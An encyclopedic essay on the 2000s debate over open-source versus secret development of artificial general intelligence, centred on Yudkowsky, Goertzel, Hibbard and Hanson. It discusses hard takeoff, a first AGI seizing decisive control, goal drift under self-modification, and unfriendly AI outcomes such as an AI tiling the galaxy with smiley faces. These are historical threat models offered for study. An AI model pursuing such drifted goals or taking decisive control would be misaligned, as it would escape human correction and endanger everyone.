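# Open-source versus secretive development of artificial general intelligence in the safety debates of the 2000s

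## What was the dispute, and who took part in it?

From about 1999 to 2013, a small group of researchers, programmers and futurists argued over how people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to think and learn across the whole range of tasks that people can do. Some wanted a small, carefully chosen team to build it and keep the code secret, while others wanted to put the code on the internet for anyone to read, use and change. Nobody was close to building an AGI, so the two sides were arguing in advance about which approach would make the first one less likely to be a disaster.

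Fairly late in the debate, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) asked in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* whether a select group, with scientific brilliance and "moral uprightness" among its qualifications, should develop AGI in a top-secret installation (the closed approach), or whether the work should go on in public, as it does with the Linux operating system (the open approach). They also asked whether there was a sensible option in between.

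### The machine they had in mind

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" was fairly new at the time. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI, and he thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested the new phrase, and Goertzel spread it. He later found out that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 article. The phrase contrasts with narrow AI such as IBM's Deep Blue, which could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else. Goertzel admits that "general" is a loose word, since any real system will be better at some problems than at others.

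To get from programs like Deep Blue to a general intelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) proposed in *The Plan to Singularity* to write a "seed AI", a program at first less able than a person but able to redesign itself. Each redesign would make it somewhat better at the next, until it had passed the human level. The "Singularity" of the title is the creation of an intelligence greater than ours. The nearest precedent Yudkowsky could find was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that consisted mostly of heuristics, or rules of thumb, written as small pieces of code. Some of these heuristics spliced and altered others, including the ones that did the altering. Many of the results crashed, and Eurisko discarded those and carried on. Yudkowsky pointed out that Eurisko had no general intelligence, but it was an example of a program modifying its own parts.

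The speed of such a loop matters to the choice between open and closed development. In a hard takeoff, an AI goes from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence too fast for people to react. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had days or hours in mind, while the definition in LessWrong's *ai takeoff* extends to months. In a soft takeoff, the AI improves slowly enough for people to watch it, test it and keep some control. If the takeoff is hard, whoever builds the AI first may have no chance to repair a mistake, and outside critics would have to find it before anyone runs the program. A soft takeoff leaves time to correct mistakes, and also for rivals to catch up.

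In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky also defined the debate's other recurring term. A Friendly AI is an advanced AI that acts for human benefit and continues to do so as it changes itself. He defined it by behaviour and left the mechanism open, so an AI could qualify without a copy of human friendship instincts. Because the AI might quickly become far more capable, he thought its designers could not rely on it remaining unintelligent or believing something false, and should not assume they could control it by force. Goertzel and Pitt complained that nobody had ever specified exactly what Friendliness means. The complaint is fair, since Yudkowsky's own glossary entry begins with the word "Intuitively". Goertzel's version was an AI that promotes human joy and growth while respecting people's freedom to choose.

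### Open-source software around 2000

Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it. Companies that sell software usually keep the source private and ship only the compiled version, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read. The major counterexample of the 1990s was Linux, a professional-quality operating system that several thousand part-time developers around the world had built with the source open to all of them.

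The term "open source" dates from a meeting in Palo Alto on 3 February 1998, shortly after Netscape announced that it would release the source code of its web browser. According to the Open Source Initiative (2006), which grew out of that meeting, those present wanted a practical, business-minded name to replace the more political "free software". Christine Peterson suggested the term. According to her account, *How I coined the term 'open source'*, she was then executive director of the Foresight Institute, a futurist organisation chaired by the nanotechnology writer K. Eric Drexler. Some of the same circle also met through Foresight to discuss AI. In October 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that he had recently given a talk on Friendly AI at a Foresight gathering, with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in the audience. It was therefore natural for people in these circles to ask whether AGI should be open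 source too.

A program's licence determines whether it is legally open source. The Initiative's *Open Source Definition* requires the licence to let anyone modify the program and pass on the modified version, and to give people who receive it that way the same rights as those who got it from the original source. Anyone may therefore start a fork, a separate project that begins from a copy of the code, and the original developers cannot stop them. This is a healthy check on bad management when the program handles mail, but with an AGI it could let a stranger take ten years of careful work and remove its safeguards.

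The programmers in the dispute took much of their thinking about it from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond 1997), an essay that describes two styles of building software. In the cathedral style, a few experts work in isolation and release nothing until it is ready. In the bazaar style, developers release early and often, and accept contributions from nearly anyone. Raymond had believed that the most important and complex software needed the cathedral style, until Linux changed his mind. He then tested the bazaar style on his own mail program, fetchmail, and judged it a success. He also drew from Linux the maxim that with enough readers of the code, every bug is easy for someone to find, which is known as Linus's law after Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds.

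An AGI would presumably be among the most complex programs ever written, so there was an obvious case for developing it in either of Raymond's styles. Yudkowsky cited him in support of each, first when he planned an open-source AI and again when he gave up the plan.

### What can be open, and what can be closed

"Open" could mean several things, and the participants did not always distinguish them. In the most literal sense, a project was open if it published its source code. A project could also share its design ideas without sharing code, since a team can publish long papers on how its AI will think without showing outsiders the program. A project could also be open or closed about its existence and progress. If it hid both, the public would learn of the AGI only once it was running, if at all.

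Publishing the code does not settle who chooses the machine's goals or who gives the order to switch it on. Readers who dislike what the original team is doing can complain or start a fork, but they get no vote on what the team does with its own copy. A closed project could also, at least in principle, answer to a government or an elected board.

In the summer of 2001 the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, was open about its aim, ideas and tools but not its AI's code, so its approach was closed but not secretive. In June it published *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length design document, and asked for comments. On 12 July, in reply to someone who had asked why the Institute had no public coding project, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that it might open-source some of its programming tools but that the AI itself did not seem like "the kind of thing that could be open-sourced". He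 explained in a follow-up post that even a part-time volunteer on the AI would belong to a closed-source project. Later that month the Institute launched Flare, an open-source programming language that it wanted for its work. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) added that Flare was only a tool and would not determine the AI's design.

### The people

Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity* before there was an institute to carry it out. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit, was founded in July 2000, with Yudkowsky as a research fellow and its best-known voice. It grew into a meeting place as well as a research group, and by the time of its *Strategic Plan* (2011), its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, drew about 1,000 people. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

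Ben Goertzel came to the subject as a builder of AI systems. He had been chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, and in 2001 he founded another, Novamente. By September 2008, Novamente had more than 20 people and had worked for clients such as Northrop Grumman and the NIH Clinical Center, according to the profile *Ben Goertzel* (2008). Goertzel was the leading practitioner of open-source AGI, through the OpenCog project, but according to UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, his company's own AI engine was proprietary.

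Bill Hibbard worked on scientific visualisation, the making of images from data, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. His Vis5D, from 1989, was by his account the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualisation. He wrote in *Open Source AI* that the generosity of its users had been strong enough to reshape his general political attitudes, and his case for open AGI is more political than Goertzel's.

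The two sides also worked together. Goertzel's praise appeared at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, which he called the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Hibbard dates his appointment as the Institute's Director of Research to early 2007. In 2008 the Institute, which had turned down open source for its own AI, joined Novamente in funding the start of OpenCog, an open-source AI project. According to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, one of the two developers the Institute funded that January was Joel Pitt, who later co-wrote *Nine Ways* with Goertzel.

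### Where they argued

Most of the early exchanges took place by email. The Extropians list was for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the list as the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism. SL4 was a narrower list for people who already took such ideas seriously, and Yudkowsky and Goertzel were trading comments on Friendly AI there by October 2000. A third list dealt with AGI itself.

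The University of Memphis hosted the first conference on AGI in March 2008. The proceedings include *OpenCog* (Hart and Goertzel, 2008), a paper on OpenCog's software. Hibbard wrote *Open Source AI* for a workshop the same year. By then the Institute's supporters were moving from mailing lists to blogs. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the creation of LessWrong, a group blog on rationality that became their main forum, to between 2006 and 2009. When Goertzel described his current AGI work on his own blog in 2010, people sympathetic to the Institute filled the comments with hopes that he would fail.

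### What both sides took for granted

Despite that hostility, the participants agreed on a good deal. Hibbard saw "little doubt" that people would create machines much more intelligent than themselves during the twenty-first century. Yudkowsky (2000) was aiming for an earlier date, and gave 2010 as the target when he announced *The Plan to Singularity* on the Extropians list. Goertzel was trying to build such a machine.

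Everyone in the dispute thought AGI could do harm. Yudkowsky held that the damage from a failure of Friendliness could be arbitrarily large. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, agreed that in the worst case AGI could wipe out humanity. Hibbard expected mass unemployment under existing laws, and feared that a small group might use AI to take dictatorial control over everyone else. In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then head of the Singularity Institute, opened a public dialogue with Goertzel. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, the two agreed, among other things, that humanity was on a risky course in general.

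They disagreed about how likely the disaster was and how suddenly it would come. In his October 2000 post, Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI that grew more intelligent slowly and went on working within a human economy. He hoped to talk Goertzel out of this view, or at least persuade him that it made sense to "overdesign" for the fast case anyway. He did not talk him out of it. Ten years later Goertzel still thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the intelligence of a very bright human, and he worried a lot more about nasty people getting hold of early AGIs. Hibbard thought that years or even decades might pass between the first human-level AI and an explosive rise. Someone who expects that much warning can expect to have time to work in public and learn from mistakes, but it is hard to see how someone who expects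 a few days could.

### The main documents

- 1999 to 2000: *The Plan to Singularity*, in which Yudkowsky proposed an open-source AI architecture.
- 12 July 2001: Yudkowsky's mailing-list post on why the AI itself was unsuited to open source.
- 2008: *Open Source AI*, Hibbard's case for publishing AI designs.
- 2008: the start of OpenCog, with code from Novamente and money from the Singularity Institute.
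- 29 October 2010: Goertzel's "Scary Idea" essay, his reply to the Institute's view that AGI without a proof of safety would probably end the human race.
- February 2012: *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt's proposals for improving the odds without such a proof.

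## Why did the Singularity Institute move from an open-source plan to a small closed team?

When Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity* in 1999 and 2000, he feared nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, more than any other technology. He thought it could lead to wars that killed everyone, and that a superhuman AI was the best hope of preventing them, so the AI had to come first. His target was 2010, preferably 2005. These were deadlines rather than forecasts. He thought AI and nanotechnology might both take longer, but he did not want to count on it.

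Yudkowsky also thought no single project could meet such a deadline. He considered a mind too complex for one team with a realistic budget, and thought a team working alone would spend everything on a few simple algorithms and basic tools. In a mailing-list post of 2 June 1999, he had already written that besides designing an AI, he needed a programming community capable of coding it. Open source was supposed to supply that community. He chose the open approach because it was fast, and he hoped speed would avert the catastrophe.

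### An open core with an industry around it

The plan centred on Aicore, an open-source architecture for AI programs. It would provide general abilities such as planning towards a goal, analysing causes and learning to predict. To apply it to cash flow, for example, a programmer would write a "domdule" (domain module) containing data structures for cash flows and small routines to detect simple facts about them. The module could then use all of Aicore's general abilities. Yudkowsky compared Aicore to the protocols underlying the World Wide Web, which a small group can define while the rest of the world supplies the pages.

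In this comparison, an AI industry was to supply the pages. Yudkowsky wanted to sell Aicore as a way to write software more cheaply, rather than as a replacement for human experts, which he saw as the promise AI had historically failed to keep. He put information technology at half of all capital spending in the United States, so companies would have a strong motive to adopt anything that cut its cost. Since the product would work on source code, each improvement would also be a step towards an AI that could rewrite its own code. The last stage, a true seed AI, would be a separate research project. The Institute would pay for it, and it could draw on whatever the industry had developed.

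The plan also included Flare, a programming language in which programs, their data and their running state would all be represented in XML, a text format that makes it easy to attach notes to anything. Aicore did not strictly need Flare at first, because Yudkowsky could write the early versions in Python. He wanted to begin with Flare anyway because it was easier to build, far easier to explain, and would bring in volunteers and credibility. He had half a megabyte of design notes but no finished design, and he apologised for the "vaporware".

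In a timetable he called a set of wild guesses, he predicted that a first version of Flare would be out within a year and that Aicore would be doing something impressive in two or three. He expected it to take at least four years to attract a substantial number of users. That made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic", but it left six years for the rest of the work if the target was 2010.

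Yudkowsky called open source a "force multiplier". He argued that every brilliant idea drains a closed team's resources, because somebody has to spend months programming it, while a brilliant enough idea in an open project attracts more programmers. He also thought a venture capitalist would probably insist on a proprietary architecture, leaving the project with ten full-time developers instead of one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers.

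Accepting this help meant giving up some control. Aicore had to keep moving towards seed AI, though most of its users would only want cheaper software. The Institute would have influence as maintainer of the code, but if it tried to compel the other developers, for example by adding clauses to the licence, they could fork the project and leave. Yudkowsky concluded that the Institute would have to steer by "supreme technical excellence", and that it would help that very talented programmers tend to care about ideals. He also wanted a design so modular that if a company added proprietary features to capture the users, anyone could add the same features as plug-ins. The four challenges he listed in keeping the work on course concerned incompatible versions, disputes about how minds work, and companies trying to take over the standard, but he did not list the possibility that a fork would go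 on to build a dangerous mind.

Yudkowsky worried more about patents. An American patent lasts 20 years, so if a company patented an algorithm that every mind needs, the deadline would pass before the patent expired. He proposed a "patentleft" licence, modelled on copyleft, which uses copyright law to keep free code free. Anyone who developed a module on top of Aicore, even a closed-source commercial one, would automatically give open-source projects the right to use any patent on it. He was unsure whether the Institute would have to patent Aicore itself to make this binding.

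Some of his other precautions, which are easy to misread today, were meant to keep AI development going if governments banned the research. He suggested keeping copies of all materials at offshore sites, being ready to move the project to Australia or China, and, in the worst case, going underground, with anonymous contributors submitting encrypted code. For a similar reason, he had dropped an earlier idea of running the finished AI across the whole internet, which would have made it a tempting target for regulators and protesters.

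In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky was hardly worried about what other people might do with his AI designs. He was reluctant to describe his planned programming language, Flare, in detail, in case somebody released a poor imitation and spoiled its reception. He had no such fear for the AI, because he thought anyone bright enough to implement part of Aicore without him would be "bright enough to do their own navigation", meaning they could work out for themselves how to reach a good future. The later case for secrecy assumes that someone might be able to build an AI without being able to work this out.

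### The reversal of 2000 and 2001

Sometime between the Institute's founding in July 2000 and his last edit to the page on 25 April 2001, Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the plan warning that much of it was obsolete. The Institute no longer planned to use open-source development, and might not need an AI industry either. "A private research team" would design the seed AI in three stages. Yudkowsky explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had supposed. If it turned out to be harder, the old plan would still be a valid fallback.

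Not everybody in Yudkowsky's circle agreed. Members of the SL4 list were discussing an open-source seed AI that April, and on the Extropians list Adrian Tymes urged Yudkowsky to publish everything, including notes detailed enough for a stranger to build the system. In Tymes's experience, complex one-man projects never get finished, and people who keep a design in their heads can fool themselves about how complete it is. He also argued for openness on safety grounds, giving a single-digit probability that the choice would decide between a Friendly AI around 2005 to 2010 and an unfriendly one around 2030 or later.

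Yudkowsky explained why he had rejected open source for the AI in a post of 12 July 2001, replying to a list member called Reason. He wrote that he had once planned an open-source AI, but that reading Raymond had taught him a generally intelligent AI was the wrong type of project. He argued that open source works best when the developers already understand what they are making, as with Linux, which was not the first version of Unix. An open-source project is also very hard to start without running code that does something cool, and an AI might need a great deal of code before it could do anything at all. Open source also suits loosely coordinated teams, whereas an AI would probably need a very tightly knit one, especially at the beginning.

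None of these reasons is about safety, even though Reason had asked directly whether ten or twenty part-time helpers could damage the mission. Yudkowsky could have answered that publishing AI code was dangerous if he had thought so. He was already thinking about dangerous AI, since his *Creating Friendly AI* had come out four weeks earlier, but he apparently did not yet connect the danger with publishing code.

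Reason answered Yudkowsky point by point, arguing that every software project, open or closed, needs a clear design before the work can be divided, and that partly finished tools and demonstration models are enough to attract developers. A close-knit team might have to outline the initial design, but in every project Reason had seen, at least 80% of the programming time was spent implementing what someone had already specified. Reason therefore thought the Institute should define a framework for components, publish it and see who volunteered to build them.

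In the open-source plan, Yudkowsky had written that the strategy was only possible because a mind could be divided into shared infrastructure and separate content. By July 2001 he no longer believed that the difficult part could be divided this way. In his follow-up post, he granted that a volunteer could take on any piece with clear boundaries. But he placed the core of the work in "the cognitive-science stratosphere", where everyone on the team would need deep understanding, and he expected the problem to grow as they tried to solve it.

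This reversed his rule from 2000, which required open code for any project that led directly to the Singularity but allowed side products, such as teaching programs, to be closed. Now the tools could be open, but the AI had to be closed.

The three reasons are sensible engineering advice, but they only cover the early years of a project. Once the team has a settled design and a program that does something impressive, the first two no longer apply and the third is much weaker. At that point, someone who held only these reasons would want to publish the code, while someone who feared what others might do with it would be most reluctant to.

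### When safety became the reason

The change was gradual. In June 2002, Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list with Eugen Leitl, who thought any seed AI that took off would by default be a "Blight", after the hostile superintelligence in a Vernor Vinge novel. Yudkowsky objected to the word "default". He also said it did not matter whether the Institute built the seed AI, since any other "sufficiently competent" group could arrive at exactly the same result. He was already asking for a standard of competence that most volunteers would not meet, but he had not yet said that publishing was harmful.

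By late 2008 Yudkowsky sounded a lot more like Leitl. He was debating the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky wrote that a good future would take "careful crafting of the first superintelligence", and that the easy, natural course was fatal.

By 2009 at the latest, Yudkowsky was objecting directly to published code on safety grounds, in this case the code of Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he had regretted that Lenat never released the source, because a thousand programmers would otherwise have been playing with it. He had wanted to duplicate Eurisko's abilities, and then exceed them, in open-source code. When the LessWrong post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) proposed almost exactly this, Yudkowsky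 replied that he was glad the source was unpublished and that an open version would be no service to the human species.

He explained that a Friendly AI has to modify itself precisely, or its goals may drift as it rewrites its code, and that this requires a precise theory of its own intelligence. Eurisko modified itself by throwing together whatever worked. He regarded it as a first step along a path that, if people followed it far enough, "leads to shattered planets", though he did not think Eurisko itself was anywhere near dangerous.

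Several readers were unconvinced. One called this security by obscurity, and thought it better for well-meaning researchers to know as much as malicious ones so they could prepare countermeasures. Another feared that if the best minds avoided ambitious AI, humanity would stay on one planet with dwindling resources and everyone within weapon range of each other. Yudkowsky had started from much the same fear in 2000, but had since come to fear ambitious AI more.

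### The mature argument

Put together, what Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote and said between 2008 and 2013 amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. The first AGI may be decisive, because it could improve itself so fast that nobody could stop it or catch up.
2. Most possible AGI designs are unfriendly.
3. Builders cannot add friendliness to a finished AGI, so they must design for it from the start.
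4. Published work on building AGI helps every builder, including the careless ones.

It follows that a careful team should get there first, and that it should keep to itself whatever would help others to overtake it.

Yudkowsky supported the claim that the first AGI may be decisive with an analogy to nuclear fission. A reactor's behavior depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. If an accident pushes this number just above one, to 1.0006, the output of neutrons can double in a tenth of a second and destroy the reactor before anyone can react. He thought an AI that used its intelligence to improve its intelligence might cross a similar threshold. The analogy is good evidence that some processes have such thresholds, but not that AI research is one of them, and Hanson doubted that it was. Hanson (2011) recalls in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the two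 later debated live whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs.

The claim that most AI designs are unfriendly rests on the premise that a machine's goals would have to be exactly right. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that learns to value happiness from pictures of smiling people, and then turns the galaxy into tiny molecular smiley faces. He thought an AI needed exactly the right ultimate values and had to preserve them through a billion successive changes to its own code, and he admitted that he did not know how to build such an AI. In his 2010 "Scary Idea" essay, Goertzel mostly attacked the premise that the goals must be so exact.

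In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed with three sceptical outsiders whether friendliness could be added late in development, in a conversation transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Muehlhauser compared a Friendly AI to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different architecture from the start because they need guarantees about its behaviour. Yudkowsky said that a friendly architecture leaves many places inside it where engineers can use whatever method works. He was "much gloomier" about starting with whatever worked and trying to put friendliness on top.

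Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought this too absolute. He argued that the more technical research was done into safety, the later builders could add it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked about a vision system trained by statistical learning without regard for safety. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to put one into a Friendly AI if engineers understood the learning algorithm and the module made no decisions about policy. This sizeable concession limits the premise to the parts of an AI that choose actions or rewrite code, and suggests that a team could safely publish quite a lot of other work.

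The claim about published work depends on the extra time that careful builders need, since publication helps them too. In Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, a fictional Dr. Good discovers the principles of AI and holds off on building a superintelligence until she has tested it properly. But she puts her results on the internet, where Dr. Amoral finds them and switches on his own machine at once. How large a lead Dr. Good would need is a question for models of a race, but the story does show that she should withhold research on making AI powerful. Her safety research would be worth giving to Dr. Amoral if he could be persuaded to use it, and the Singularity Institute had published its ideas on Friendliness from the start.

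The argument depends most on the premise that the first AGI would be decisive. If that is false, an unfriendly AGI might still do great harm, but there would be time for repairs, other AGIs could help contain it, and a careless builder who finished first would gain only a head start. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, stated this condition explicitly in an email that Willison (2024) quotes, where he warned against publishing everything on the supposition that a hard takeoff occurs and that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI.

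Yet Yudkowsky already believed that the first AGI would be decisive when he favoured open source. *The Plan to Singularity* proposed creating at least one superhuman mind powerful enough to prevent catastrophe and letting it decide what to do next. If such a mind is likely to be benevolent, its decisive power is a reason to build it quickly and welcome volunteers. After he concluded that most such minds would be lethal, the same premise became a reason to be careful about who helped.

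### Could a small closed team have won?

The argument also assumes that the careful team can finish first, which the list omits. If it cannot, its secrecy only removes the most careful people from a race that somebody else will win.

Hanson doubted that isolated teams win such races. In November 2008 he asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 how computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, and astonished a thousand computer professionals with a demonstration in 1968. Within a few years Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thought Engelbart had the key insights, but that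 effective tools also require thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky's answer was that AIs of different designs cannot easily share knowledge or improvements. If two such AIs each learn what an apple is, each stores the concept in a form the other cannot read. In 2008, developers could not buy ready-made knowledge to plug into a new AI program, and the designs he had seen at AGI conferences had almost nothing in common. An AI would find it much easier to improve its own code than to sell the improvement to an AI with different code. By the time AIs could trade improvements freely, they would understand AI theory well enough to have taken off already. If they did form a trading economy, people would be left out of it, as if it were a country in which they could not invest.

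In "Shared AI Wins", a post of 6 December 2008, Hanson replied that every new technology starts out in many different forms and then settles on a standard. He said that visionaries at conferences always have incompatible designs, while commercial developers try much harder to be compatible. He thought an AI would need a huge amount of content as well as a good architecture, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share enough standards to pool their improvements. Yudkowsky asked whether human babies don't manage with just raw data and the right architecture. Hanson answered that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that their parents then tell them much more. He said an AI's designers would likewise have to find a way for it to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows.

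Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky's point about incompatible designs applies to rival projects. The contributors to a single open-source project all work on the same design, so they hardly face the barrier he described. He allowed for an exception of this kind when he mentioned AIs built on purpose to trade within one family of code, and Aicore would have been such a family. But Hanson's argument does not quite favour open source either, because he was arguing against isolation, and companies can share standards, license technology and buy components from each other while keeping most of their code secret.

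Later developments fit Hanson's view better on this point. In a discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one commenter gave Yudkowsky the advantage for expecting AI soon and for expecting very general architectures. The commenter gave Hanson the advantage on the importance of computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world, and also on human content, because the leading systems relied so heavily on imitating what people had written and done. A small team working in private would have had trouble obtaining any of these things. Large companies have obtained all of them without publishing everything, so the evidence counts against the small size of the Institute's team much more than against its being closed.

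Hanson also questioned whether the careful team had to win. He thought the danger came from the project leaders who most underestimated the problem. If everyone could be persuaded to take it seriously, he argued, they would isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values and slow down when necessary, and many would work on a solution. Yudkowsky replied that goodwill would not be enough, because the solution required new mathematics and without it "all good guys are helpless". He planned to find the mathematicians by letting brilliant teenagers read the blog and waiting a bit.

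In January 2013 Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala pointed out that a lead in the theory of friendliness gives no lead in building an AGI. Even if the Institute found the mathematics it was looking for, it might still be years behind a competitor who did not care about safety. Muehlhauser's remarks that October strengthen the objection. He thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms, with a very different architecture from anything that safety-minded engineers would design. If so, the Institute was both starting late and taking a slower route. One of its supporters, Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn, had conceded part of this in a 2011 conversation with GiveWell. He said neuroscientists or AGI start-ups "absolutely could" find things that made the Institute's work moot, but with so much at stake, the chance that they might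 not was enough to justify the work.

A small team might still have won if intelligence had turned out to depend on a few deep ideas. In an August 2003 post on the Extropians list, one contributor argued that if an AI has to reach some threshold of complexity before it can improve itself, building one would take an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, whether an institute, a popular open-source initiative or a government was in charge, but that otherwise enough brains or luck would do. Yudkowsky had taken both positions. In 2000 he estimated that the Institute would need between $100 million and $1 billion, or more, to be definitely able to reach the Singularity, and a year later he hoped better theory would let a private team do it with much less.

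By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer insisted that his own team build the AI. He told Steinhardt and the others that it did not necessarily have to come from "MIRI's basement", as long as the project that built it had worked from the ground up with far more concern for safety than any he could then observe. This avoids much of Fox and Sotala's objection, since a large, well-funded project could be the careful one. But someone would have to persuade that project to be careful before it chose its architecture, and Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of persuading a project that was already close to finishing.

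## Would many readers of the code make an AGI safer?

In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard favored publishing the design of an AGI, partly because he worried about corruption and partly because even a careful team can overlook its own mistakes. Starting from Yudkowsky's hope of proving that an AI would stay friendly as it changed itself, he argued that openness helps whether or not such a proof is possible.

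Hibbard thought that if nobody could prove an AGI design safe, the next best approach was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws in it, and anyone can study an open design. A proof may well contain an error, and mathematicians find errors best when proofs are public. Even a correct proof covers only designs that meet its conditions, so somebody also has to check that the actual design meets them.

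A closed team could get some of the benefit of outside review by publishing its proof and withholding its code, much as the Singularity Institute published its ideas. Outsiders could then check the mathematics, but they would have to place a lot of trust in the team's word that the program matched it. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), Fox and Sotala warned that the Institute's eventual proof might be wrong, and that any working AGI would have to stray far from its mathematically perfect origins.

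MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* describes how cryptographers have met both problems. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature with a proof that it was secure. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break, because the four-page proof contained an error. Michael Rabin proved that reading messages encrypted with his 1979 system was as hard as factoring a very large number, but his proof did not allow for an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that such an attacker could break the system much more easily. In both cases outsiders found the fault in a published scheme, as Hibbard would expect. But they had only a few pages to read, and finding the error in the signature proof still took two years.

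### Could anyone prove that an AI is friendly?

Hibbard doubted that a proof was possible, and cited a debate on Shane Legg's blog in September 2006. By Hibbard's account, Legg proved that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions as it evolved.

A related theorem that Legg published that year shows the kind of obstacle he had in mind. *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) studies programs that read a sequence of ones and zeros and guess what comes next. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is powerful if it can learn to predict every sequence up to some high complexity *n*.

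A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity *n* must have a complexity of about *n* itself. For any predictor, a programmer can write a slightly longer program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its prediction. The predictor gets every digit of that program's output wrong, so there is always a sequence about as complex as the predictor that it cannot learn.

This limits what can be proved. Suppose mathematicians could prove, for arbitrarily large *n*, that some particular predictor was powerful. A short program could then search all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind, and print the predictor. Apart from fixed instructions, the program would only need to contain the number *n*, which takes few digits to write. It would therefore be far shorter than *n* but generate something of complexity about *n*, which is a contradiction. Beyond a certain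 level, then, powerful predictors exist, but nobody working within a given set of axioms can prove that any one of them is powerful. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

That is a serious limit on proving what an AI can do. Whether it matters for friendliness is less clear, since an engineer might prove that an AI's goals survive a rewrite without proving how well the AI predicts anything.

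Later impossibility results leave a similar gap. Jilk (2016) showed that no program can determine, for agents in general, whether they meet a given standard of behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proved that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AGIs infallibly, completely and tractably. These results rule out a universal safety test. But a team that develops one design together with its proof does not need such a test, because it can discard every design it fails to prove safe, including many that are safe. Yudkowsky had made much the same point about computer chips in a 2005 comment that MIRI quotes. He said that no known algorithm could prove a chip design correct unaided within the age of the universe, but that a machine can verify the proof if people choose the intermediate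 steps.

Goertzel and Pitt had more practical doubts. They thought a proof would need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics and a formal definition of Friendliness, though moral philosophers have long struggled to formalise morality. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would also need a formal model of the physical world, and physics still lacks a complete and consistent theory. Legg raised a similar difficulty, which Yudkowsky hoped to avoid by proving something about the AI's intentions instead.

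### From outcomes to intentions

Hibbard argued that Yudkowsky could not prove a constraint on an AI's intentions without also proving that the AI can achieve a constraint on what happens in the physical world, because that is where it has to carry out its intentions.

A programmer can prove that a chess program always plays the move its search rates highest, even if they cannot prove that it will win a game. The programmer can also write a faster version and prove that it picks the same moves. Both proofs are about how the program chooses moves, and neither requires a theory of its opponents.

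Yudkowsky (2005) had described this kind of proof in *Technical definitions of FAI*, the year before his debate with Legg. He defined Friendliness as an invariant, a property that stays the same through every change, and one that a self-improving AI can be proved to obey. The proof would assume that the chips behaved as their designer said. He wanted the calculation to include some probability of hardware error, and he wanted to ensure that no single flipped bit could destroy the system. Hibbard is right that the hardware is part of the physical world, but it is a small, engineered part, and much easier to model than everything the AI might affect.

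Yudkowsky also wrote, in a passage that Yampolskiy (2020) quotes in *On Controllability of AI*, that an impossibility proof against his view would have to establish one of two things. The first is that an AI cannot rewrite itself many times with a known, low total risk of changing its goals. The second is that programmers cannot reliably tie the AI's decisions to the consequences they want, as represented in its changing model of the world. Legg's argument, at least as Hibbard reports it, establishes neither.

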